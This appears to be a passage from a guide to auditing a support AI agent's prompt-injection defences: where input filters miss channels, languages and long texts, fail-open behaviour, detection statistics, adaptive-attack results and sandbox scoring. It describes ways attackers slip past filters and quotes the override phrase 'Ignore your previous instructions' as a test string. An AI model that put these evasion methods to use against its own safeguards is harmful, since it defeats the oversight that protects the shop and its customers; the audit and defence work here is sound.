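Windows from the same document resemble each other, so false positives probably cluster in the same documents. The rate per document would then be below 1.4% but at least 0.1%. The auditor should ask whether a supplier's quoted false positive rate applies to windows or whole documents.

The harness also needs a rule for combining the scores. For detectors that split their input, Liu used the highest score, which is the sensible choice. The average of the 14 scores above is 0.11, so a harness that averaged scores would pass almost any long document with one hostile paragraph.

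Many detectors default to a threshold of 0.5. The shop should set its own by scoring its own harmless mail, since a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The auditor should also check whether a high score means safe or malicious. *RAISED* (2026) uses a safety score, so a text counts as an injection when it scores below 0.5. Testing one harmless text and one plainly malicious one is enough to reveal a reversed comparison.

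### Blocking, flagging or removing

In *RAISED*, the harness replaces the entire flagged tool result with a notice that it has omitted the data. The support agent would therefore lose the whole order record because of one odd delivery note, and could no longer work out the refund. If the harness scores each field separately, it can remove only the delivery note and keep the prices.

Blocking the whole email protects better against attacks but is worse for honest customers. OWASP advises telling users when a filter has blocked their input, unless the input is clearly malicious.

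Flagging lets the email through but changes what happens next. Nakrani's *Input Handling* suggests limiting the agent to read-only tools when the score is fairly high, and requiring human review when a very high score coincides with a risky action. This suits the shop well because, after the courier's automatic reply raises a false alarm, the agent can still look up the order and draft an answer, and a person decides on the refund. The harness has to enforce the restriction.

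The auditor sends a test email that the filter will flag and confirms that the configured response happens. Some filters have a trial mode that only writes to the log, and somebody may have forgotten to switch that mode off.

### Which texts the filter examines

A filter can't block input that arrives through a channel it doesn't check. To find unchecked channels, the auditor puts a different harmless marker, such as `filter-check-attachment-4182`, in each input channel and runs the agent on a test copy of the stack.

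| Channel | Where the marker goes | A gap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The subject and body of an email | The filter gets only the body |
| Attachment | A PDF and a photographed receipt | The harness extracts the text after the filter has run |
| Retrieved document | A page of the shop's returns policy | The shop checked the page once and somebody has edited it since |
| Tool result | The delivery note of a test order | The filter covers only the mailbox |
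| Tool description | A test copy of an MCP server | The harness loads descriptions at start-up without a check |
| Stored memory | A note from an earlier test conversation | The harness checks new messages but not saved notes |

The auditor then looks for each marker in the filter's log and in the captured request that the harness sent to the model. A marker that appears in the request but not in the log has reached the model unchecked, which is a finding. If a marker appears in neither, the text never arrived, and the auditor has to repeat the test.

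This works only if the log covers every text the filter examined. If the filter logs only the texts it flags, as many do, it won't record a meaningless marker, so the auditor adds a temporary rule that flags the markers. If the log stores digests instead of text to protect customers' privacy, the auditor needs full text logging on the test copy.

It makes more sense to check each untrusted text as the harness adds it than to check the complete input just before the model reads it. The complete input includes the shop's own standing instructions, which a filter could easily mistake for an injection. OWASP likewise recommends checking as early as possible, for instance when data arrives from another service. It also warns that an attacker can divide an instruction into parts that each look harmless, so a second check on all the untrusted text together is worthwhile for conversations with several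 messages.

The log should also show that the filter received the right label for each text. *Azure Prompt Shields*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, describes how Microsoft's hosted filter, Prompt Shields, has one input for the user's prompt and another for documents and tool results. If a harness fills in only the first, the filter doesn't check any order records. Labels also affect accuracy. The detector Sheltron's false positive rate on one benchmark fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled tool results correctly rather than as "other".

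Prompt Shields can also mark documents as less trustworthy before the model reads them. Microsoft leaves this option, called spotlighting, off by default, so the auditor should check the setting if the security plan relies on it.

### Other languages

Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, and Microsoft advises customers to do their own testing. Neither list includes Dutch or Polish. The smaller version of Prompt Guard was built on a model without multilingual training, and Meta reports a larger gap between the two versions on multilingual text.

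Even if the shop sells only in Germany, an attacker can write in any language the agent's model understands, and the model probably understands far more languages than the filter was tested on. OWASP recommends measuring how many attacks each detector misses in every supported language. The shop could send emails in any other language to a person.

Filters need a separate test on text that mixes languages. In 24.4% of the page pairs that Chen and colleagues collected, mostly from real websites, the injection and the page had no language in common, usually because the injection was in English and the page was not. A filter that detects a text's language from its opening lines and picks a model to match might miss an injected English paragraph in a Polish email.

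### Text beyond the length limit

When a text exceeds a filter's length limit, the filter can split it, return an error or check only the beginning. Checking only the beginning is the most dangerous because nothing appears to go wrong. Liu followed each detector's documentation, which for most of them meant cutting long texts at the limit. A filter that stops after 512 tokens would leave 91% of the courier correspondence unchecked.

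Prompt Shields accepts prompts of up to 10,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield* documentation says that longer prompts fail with an error unless the software splits them first, and that TrueFoundry's product sends at most 9,500 characters at a time. An error is fine as long as the harness doesn't treat it as "no injection found".

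To test this, the auditor takes a sentence that the filter reliably flags, such as Meta's example, "Ignore your previous instructions", and puts it at the beginning of a 6,000-token document, then in the middle, then at the end. The filter should flag all three versions and pass the same document without the sentence.

### When the filter gives no answer

If the filter crashes or takes too long, the harness can let the email through (failing open) or hold it (failing closed). As with the model scanner, developers may choose to fail open to avoid delays. An attacker may then be able to get past the filter by slowing it down, for example with a very long email.

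Time-outs can be common even without an attack. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*'s test, the smaller Prompt Guard took 49 ms per text, but the slowest 5% took at least 324 ms. If the shop's filter behaved the same way and the harness waited only 300 ms, at least 1,000 of the 20,000 daily texts would go unchecked.

A judge can also refuse to answer. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages. Counting each refusal as an alarm raised its false positive rate on HTML pages from 6.5% to 23.6%. Counting refusals as passes would be worse, since an attack on the page may be what made the model refuse.

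The support agent should fail closed, because email replies can be delayed. An hour's outage would delay about 830 texts, which the harness can queue and check later. A live chat agent can't make customers wait that long, but it could continue with read-only tools.

The auditor tests each kind of failure on a copy of the system:

- The filter is switched off.
- It answers only after the time limit.
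- It returns a reply without a score.
- The judge refuses to answer.

Each time, the test email must stay in the queue, the agent must call no tools, and the log must record a failure instead of a score. Some programs set the score to 0 before they call the filter, so an error looks the same as a harmless email. Once the filter works again, the queued email must go through normally.

### How OWASP and FINOS word the requirement

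FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, publishes a catalogue of controls for cloud services. FINOS's control *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation* has two short requirements, while OWASP's AI Exchange describes the control at length and explains how to implement it.

| Point | FINOS | OWASP AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to check | Untrusted input "such as user queries, RAG data or tool output" | Also images, audio, metadata, uploaded files and earlier messages |
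| Method | "Validated", without further detail | Normalisation and detection, with a language model as judge for high-risk uses |
| After a detection | The input "MUST be blocked or sanitised" | Filter the input, stop processing or write an alert to the log, depending on confidence |
| Languages | Not mentioned | Measure missed attacks for each supported language |
| Filter failure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

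"RAG data" means documents the system retrieves for the model to read. FINOS marks its text as a development version, so an audit report should give the date as well as the requirement number.

FINOS is easier to audit against because its requirements are firm. A filter that only logs its detections could follow OWASP's guidance but would fail the second FINOS requirement. The first FINOS requirement is weaker than it looks, because an organization could claim to have "validated" an email by checking its length, though OWASP's detail helps the auditor reject that claim.

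A strict reading of the FINOS wording would also rule out letting the model process a flagged email with read-only tools, even though that may serve customers better than blocking the email. A shop that has to comply with FINOS could remove the flagged passage from the model's input and show the original email to an employee.

Neither text mentions tool descriptions or covers what to do when the filter fails. The organization should write its own rules for both, so the auditor has something to test against.

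## Measuring how well an input filter works

Suppliers usually describe a filter by its detection rate, the share of hostile texts it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags. Both rates describe only the classifier. For the whole agent, the auditor also needs to know how often an attack leads to the tool call the attacker wanted, and what share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes with the filter on.

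### Four measures from one test

Suppose the auditor sends 400 hostile emails and 1,000 ordinary requests through a copy of the support agent, first without the filter and then with it. Each ordinary request involves three texts: an email, an attachment and an order record. The results here are invented.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Not applicable | 380 of 400 hostile emails (95%) |
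| False positive rate | Not applicable | 30 of 3,000 harmless texts (1%) |
| Attack success at the tool call | 16 of 400 (4%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Tasks completed | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 873 of 1,000 (87.3%) |

The filter catches 95% of the hostile emails but prevents only a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. Most of the 380 emails it caught were crude attempts that the model would have ignored anyway, while 12 of the 20 it missed worked. The detection rate gives crude and dangerous attempts the same weight. The false positive rate is also misleading, because a request can contain several texts and one flagged text can stop the whole request. Wrongly flagging 1% of texts affects 3% of requests.

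To test the filter, the auditor counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the forbidden call, even if the payment service then rejects it, because the rejection is evidence that the refund limit works, not the filter. To measure the whole stack, the auditor separately counts the calls that went through.

### Why almost all alarms are false

The support agent reads 20,000 texts a day. If two are hostile, a filter with the rates above produces these alarms:

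```
real alarms:   2 × 0.95       = 1.9
false alarms:  19,998 × 0.01  = about 200
share real:    1.9 / 201.9    = about 0.9%
```

Someone who spent two minutes on each alarm would need nearly seven hours a day to find two attacks. After a few weeks, they would probably dismiss alarms out of habit, much as Claude Code users approve most permission prompts.

Even if the filter caught both attacks every day, the share of its alarms that are real would still be only about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves 20 false alarms a day and raises the share to 8.7%. At a rate of 0.01%, about half the alarms are real.

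Two hostile texts a day is a guess, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. If somebody sent the shop 500 hostile emails in one day, the filter would raise about 475 real alarms and 195 false ones. Staff who had stopped reading individual alarms might still notice that the daily total had jumped from about 200 to 670. The auditor should therefore check that somebody also watches the total.

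### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

```
1 - 0.99^100 = 0.634, or about 63%
```

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on those added little. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may do better than the formula predicts.

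Sending an email costs almost nothing, and 100 extra emails are only 0.5% of the shop's daily texts. But a filter that catches 95% of them would raise about 95 alarms. David C similarly recommends monitoring failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it early. The shop could hold all mail from a sender after three alarms, though this would only slow an attacker who keeps opening new accounts.

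### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the auditor runs 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If one attack succeeds, the auditor needs 473 trials to make the same claim. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 trials without a success.

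The same calculation applies to false positives. After 300 harmless emails without a false alarm, the true rate could still be almost 1%, or up to 200 false alarms a day. The shop has plenty of harmless mail, so it has no good reason to stop at 300. With 3,000 emails and no false alarm, the upper limit falls to about 20 a day.

All this assumes independent trials, but 300 rewordings of one attack are closer to a single trial. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a bigger collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times. The auditor should group the test attacks by their underlying idea and report the number of groups alongside the number of emails.

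The result also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode, commissioned by Anthropic, that ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate below 0.5% if the 720 runs are treated as independent, or at about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are counted. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. Neither limit covered his attack, because the test included nothing like it.

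### AgentDojo and fixed test sets

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which researchers tested CaMeL, measures tool calls and completed tasks together. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe how one test case works:

1. The benchmark sets up a simulated environment, such as an office with an inbox, a calendar and stored files, and gives the agent tools to use there.
2. It gives the agent a user's task, such as summarising the day's appointments.
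3. It places an attacker's text somewhere the agent will read during the task, such as an email or a calendar entry.
4. When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects its answer and the state of the environment. One check determines whether the agent completed the user's task, and another whether the attacker's goal was met.

No language model judges the result, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well.

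The first version has 97 user tasks in four environments and pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. This gives 629 cases: 40 × 6 for office work, 21 × 5 for the messaging program Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so an audit report should name the version.

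AgentDojo measures completed tasks both with and without an attack. In the original tests, a classifier from the company Protect AI checked every tool result that GPT-4o received. It cut the attack success rate from about half to 8%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the agent stopped whenever the classifier flagged an injection, even when the injection was real. The AgentDojo paper also reports that the classifier raised too many false alarms. The auditor needs the completion rate without any attack to separate the two causes.

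Running all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, so testing is affordable. The support agent needs its own environment, with test orders, a refund tool and a check on the payment record, because good results on simulated hotel bookings don't establish much about refunds.

The main weakness of any such test is its fixed set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four general-purpose attacks on GPT-4o, with success rates ranging from 3.7% to 57.7% depending on the wording. A filter that stops all four may still miss others. The AgentDojo paper therefore lists testing a defence with only the default attacks as an unsuitable use of the benchmark.

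The first version also didn't cover agents that keep their context from one task to the next, so it couldn't test an attack through the support agent's saved notes. It lacked harmless instructions from third parties too. These matter for the shop because a courier may write "quote this reference in your claim", and a filter that blocks every instruction would stop the agent from following it. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the newer benchmark AgentDyn includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks.

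### What happened when attackers adapted

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran such attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

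Four of the 12 defenses were input filters. An automated search attacked them in 80 cases from AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries per case and access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These are the automated results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The second column gives the tasks completed without an attack, and the last gives the median number of queries in successful searches.

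| Filter | Tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 38 of the 97 tasks with it, compared with 72 without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would still resist attacks as well if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. With Prompt Guard, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without a filter, but Prompt Guard stopped very few attacks. It detects explicit attempts to override instructions, and many of the successful attacks didn't contain any.

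A fixed test can make a filter look more effective than it is. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so every filter appeared to be perfect. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases both with no filter and with Prompt Guard. An auditor who tests only with the filter on could mistake the model's own resistance for the filter's effect, which is why the invented test above included a run without the filter.

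People did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed. With GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Guard, only about 1% worked, but so many people tried that some still succeeded.

The search had access to the filter's score, which the shop's attackers would lack because customers can't see it. The competitors didn't have the score either, and nobody told them which defences were in place. The shop should keep the score secret anyway. OWASP advises telling users when a filter has blocked their input, which helps honest customers but also lets an attacker work out which version got through. A general notice that a colleague will look at the email reveals less.

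The search needed a median of 46 queries or fewer against every filter in the table, a modest number if each query is an email. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL because most of the selected attacks were bound to fail against an agent that makes its plan before it reads the attacker's text.

### Harmless text that filters block

*InjecGuard* (2024) uses the term "over-defence" for a filter's tendency to flag harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. The filters it examined had learned to base their verdicts on the presence of words such as "ignore". Its test set, NotInject, contains only harmless prompts, each with one, two or three such words.

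*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested newer guard models on NotInject, using 113 harmless prompts each with one, two and three trigger words. IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rates were 0% and 3.5%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 prompts, so its false-positive rate on such prompts is below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. A filter that never flags anything would also score perfectly, so this result means little without a detection rate measured at the same settings.

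NotInject uses deliberately difficult text, so its rates don't apply to ordinary mail. If 200 of the shop's 20,000 daily texts contained several trigger words and the filter flagged 10.6% of them, that would add about 21 false alarms a day, often for customers who are already annoyed.

Harmless test text should also resemble what the application reads. *CAPTURE* (2025) generated harmless prompts with trigger words for six subject areas, because a general test set can miss problems that occur in only one of them. The shop has an archive, so it doesn't need to generate much. The auditor can draw 3,000 texts at random, add a few hundred that contain trigger words, and report the results for the two groups separately. A person should read every text that the filter flags, because the archive may contain a real attack.

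### Results from 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In 2026, Anthropic's cards began to separate prompt-injection results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and later those for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison on a Gray Swan benchmark, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds the browser results.

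| Model | Test | Safeguards around the model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | Off | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | On | 1 | 2.09% |
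| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan benchmark | None reported | 15 | 20.0% |
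| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Off | 129 scenarios | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Auto mode | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The measured success rate of attacks depends as much on the test as on the model. A single attempt on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 7.03% of the time when an adaptive attacker targeted it in a coding environment. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Its makers removed duplicates, which addresses Zorz's concern, but the set of attacks is still fixed. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The involvement of two government bodies makes the comparison more credible, although the developer of the top-scoring model also took part.

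In these tests, safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by about 70% on a single attempt, but by only 27% against Opus 4.6 when the attacker had 200 attempts. The environments differ, so the extra attempts can't explain the whole gap.

The measured rate for Opus 5 in the browser was zero, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3% if the 129 scenarios count as independent trials. Auto mode also combines a check on what the model reads with a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run, so the result can't be attributed to the input filter alone. None of these figures applies to the support agent, which runs a different model without Anthropic's safeguards.

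OpenAI reports much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find injections. OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scored above 97% on several tests of indirect ones. OpenAI found no increase in wrongly refused requests. But GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so they are an easier test than an unfamiliar attacker would be. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for a later model, which are 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, the relevant figure for text in an order record.

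GPT-Red's results also suggest that automated attackers have improved since Nasr and colleagues' tests. In scenarios it had not been trained on, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers succeeded in only a small share.

Independent testers have found higher rates. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers 15 models that Cisco tested without added filters. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time with a single message and 7.9% to 88.3% with several messages. The success rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. Cisco's categories include hate speech, so the test partly measures whether a user can get forbidden content from a model, which is different from hijacking a tool. The results are still relevant to the support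 agent because a customer can write back after each reply, so the auditor should include conversations of several emails in the test.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but the result fits the pattern that a model can look immune until the test changes.

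### Whether a filter belongs in the baseline

Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited". Filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, and such attacks may be most of what an ordinary shop receives. They also raise alarms that can alert staff to an attack, whereas a refund limit would only contain it. Cisco, which sells filtering and monitoring products, goes further and argues that if no model withstands a persistent attacker, protection has to come from outside the model, including from filters and monitoring.

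The first argument against relying on filters is that they offer no guarantee. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He recommends concentrating on deterministic limits to what the system can do. He accepts techniques that make attacks harder, but advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

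David C also favours giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges, a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The support agent could then look up the customer's orders, as the customer could on the website. It could issue a refund only if the shop would let her claim the same refund through an automatic form. Automatic refunds may be reasonable for two broken glasses but not for a large order.

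The developers largely agree that prompt injection remains a problem. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic regards even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. The developers therefore combine several defences. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, and Anthropic adds classifiers. Microsoft uses Prompt Shields alongside FIDES, a design that, like CaMeL, tracks where data came from and enforces deterministic rules. They disagree with David C mostly about how much a low attack rate should count when an organisation decides what an agent may do.

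A filter can do harm when it leads people to loosen other safeguards. A shop that sees "95% detection" in a brochure may raise the refund limit to €500 or stop reviewing large refunds. Claude Code's auto mode, a real case, may well have improved on constant permission prompts, but it makes the agent's safety depend more on a probabilistic control.

A filter seems worth including in the support agent's baseline, provided no permission depends on it. To check this, the auditor can read the records of every permission change since the shop installed the filter and look for any justified by the filter. The auditor can also switch the filter off on a test copy, with the harness set to let mail through, and run the hostile emails again. More of them will probably reach the refund tool, but the payment service must still reject any refund above €50 and any refund to a card other than the one used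 to pay.

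## Grading the findings and deciding when to test again

The auditor now has dozens of results. Putting them in one table lets the shop see which requirements fail, who has to fix each failure and when each result stops being valid. This is a shortened version for the support agent, with invented results.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence | Result | Owner | New test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
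| Payment service refuses refunds above €50 | Request €50 and €50.01 on test orders | Service's log, test balances | Pass | Head of payments | Change to the refund tool or its limits |
| A person approves every refund | Request a €40 refund | Refund went out without approval | Not met, compensated | Head of payments | Change to the limits or alerts |
| Agent has only approved tools | Compare the live tool list with the shop's records | Captured request | Fail: address tool left over from a pilot | Agent developer | New tool or tool description |
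| Scripts run under a separate kernel | Try forbidden writes, compare kernel versions | Script output, RuntimeClass | Pass | Platform engineer | New kernel, runtime or image |
| Sandbox reaches only the courier | Ten connection attempts, repeated after a restart | Proxy log, auditor's server log | Pass | Network engineer | New allowed destination or proxy version |
| Courier key stays outside the sandbox | Search the sandbox, send the placeholder to a test server | Test server's log | Pass | Network engineer | New key or proxy version |
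| Servers load only the approved model | Change one character in the template | Server's log of the refusal | Pass | Model engineer | New model or loading software |
| Filter examines every untrusted text | Put a marker in each channel | Filter log and captured request | Fail: saved notes skip the filter | Agent developer | New channel or harness version |
| Filter meets the shop's error limits | 400 hostile emails, 1,000 ordinary requests | 95% detected, 1% of harmless texts flagged | Pass or fail against limits set beforehand | Security analyst | New filter version, threshold or model |

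The shop has to choose the filter's limits before the test, because otherwise it could accept whatever rates the test produced. Each owner should be one named person with the authority to change the control.

Of the two failures, the leftover address tool comes first because a hijacked agent could use it today. The gap in the filter is less urgent while the refund and mail limits hold. AISVS has no method for ranking failures, but OWASP has a separate one for agents, called AIVSS. It starts from CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, and includes a factor for existing mitigations. AIVSS cautions that its scores only rank findings, so one that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

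### Ranking the evidence

Two rows can both read "pass" on very different evidence. For the rule that the sandbox may reach only the courier, the auditor could have any of these, from weakest to strongest:

1. A policy document states the rule. Somebody intended it, and perhaps nobody implemented it.
2. The configuration contains the rule. The software may still ignore it, as Claude Code did with its setting for outgoing traffic.
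3. A log records that the proxy refused some connections. It covers only what somebody happened to try.
4. A test tried to break the rule and failed, while a permitted connection worked just before and after.

LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* is an automated check of the second kind. It scores an agent's environment 1.0 if the configuration restricts outgoing traffic to an allow-list and 0.0 otherwise. LatticeFlow states that the check does not verify enforcement at runtime, but it is still useful because running it every day takes almost no effort. For the stronger kind, Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* recommends trying to reach a server by both its name and its numeric address.

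The auditor should record the strongest evidence for each row and its date. A test from March is weaker evidence if somebody changed the configuration in April.

### Choosing a level and recording exceptions

The support agent should meet at least AISVS level 2. To decide whether that is enough, the auditor can assess the most harm the agent could do with all its permissions, including those nobody uses. An agent that could pay suppliers €100,000 would justify level 3 for its payment controls, even if it mostly answered emails.

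*C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a pre-release draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, shows what each higher level adds. At level 1, the software must block irreversible or privileged actions until a person approves them. At level 2, each approval must be tied to the exact amount and recipient, work only once and expire. Level 3 adds tested ways to reverse an action where feasible. An organisation can also adopt single requirements from a higher level where a failure would do serious damage.

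The draft lists financial transfers among the actions that need approval. Read strictly, the support agent fails, because it issues refunds up to €50 on its own. The shop has good reasons for this, so it relies on a compensating control, a different safeguard against the same risk. The idea is old: NIST, the US standards institute, had a field for compensating controls in its draft guide SP 800-26. The shop's record could read:

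- **Requirement not met:** a person approves each refund before the agent issues it.
- **Reason:** approval of every small refund would mean a prompt every three minutes at busy times.
- **Compensating control:** the payment service allows at most €50 per refund and 20 refunds an hour, pays only the original card and alerts staff at the hourly limit.
- **Evidence:** the service refused a €50.01 refund, a 21st refund within an hour and a refund to another card. The alert reached the person on duty.
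- **Remaining risk:** up to €1,000 an hour until somebody responds.
- **Accepted by:** the head of payments, until 31 March 2027 or the next change to the limits.

The result stays "not met, compensated" because changing it to "pass" would hide the exception from the next auditor. The expiry date matters because a temporary exception can easily stay in place after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

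A compensating control needs evidence at least as strong as the original control would have needed. The input filter offers no guarantee, so it could not replace the refund limit. Human approval is also a doubtful substitute if people have to give it often, because approving becomes a habit, as NVIDIA warns.

### The agent sandbox taxonomy

A grade of "pass" also doesn't show how hard a control would be to bypass. People use "sandboxed" for anything from a read-only folder to a microVM, so *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) scores sandboxes on seven layers.

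| Layer | What it covers | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent's code from the host | gVisor or Kata |
| 2. Resource limits | Processor, memory, disk and time | Limits that the host enforces |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What the agent can read, write and delete | Access to the workspace only |
| 4. Network boundary | Where it can connect | Proxy with one allowed destination |
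| 5. Credentials and secrets | Which secrets it can see | Placeholder for the courier's key |
| 6. Action governance | What it may do with the access it has | Refund limits |
| 7. Observability and audit | Whether people can see what it did | Logs outside the sandbox |

The scoring guide, available in a copy from aliathiullah, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives each layer a strength from 0 to 4:

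- **0, none:** nothing enforces a restriction.
- **1, cooperative:** the agent's code can ignore the restriction or get round it.
- **2, software-enforced:** a separate program enforces it. Code in the sandbox can't change the rule, but the operator can.
- **3, kernel-enforced:** the kernel enforces it, and not even the operator can loosen it during the session.
- **4, structural:** the thing to protect or attack doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

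A second score, granularity, runs from 0 to 3. An on/off switch gets 1, an allow-list gets 2, and rules that depend on the content of each request get 3. A layer's full score is the two numbers with a point between them.

While the support agent's scripts did only arithmetic, its sandbox had no network, so its network boundary scored 4.1. Once the shop let the scripts query the courier, a firewall had to force their traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and checks each query. This scores 2.3, because the control is finer but weaker now that it depends on software that somebody can misconfigure. If the shop had only given the scripts the proxy's address in a setting and left a direct route open, the strength would be 1, however sophisticated the proxy.

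The courier's key is harder to score because the shop's proxy fits two descriptions in the guide, placeholder substitution (strength 3) and a credential proxy that keeps secrets out of the sandbox (strength 4). The guide's rule is to choose the lower score when in doubt, so the auditor records 3.3 until a search of the sandbox confirms that the key is absent. An active OAuth passthrough setting would lower the strength to 1, because the guide caps any control that has an escape hatch. Even a score of 4 would not have revealed the flaw in Docker Sandboxes, where the proxy could send the real key to the wrong server although the key never entered the sandbox.

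Scores for whole products need similar caution. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that nearly all of the taxonomy's 26 product scores come from documentation. The taxonomy includes a program that probes a sandbox from inside, which gives better evidence. However, the program can score a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel as having no isolation, and it can't detect logs kept outside the sandbox.

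The taxonomy scores a combination of two products by taking the higher strength at each layer. In its example, the sandbox service E2B scores 1.1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets from environment variables, while the policy tool Warden scores 2.3, which becomes the combined score. That score is valid only if the operator also removes the secrets from the environment variables, so the auditor has to test the combination itself.

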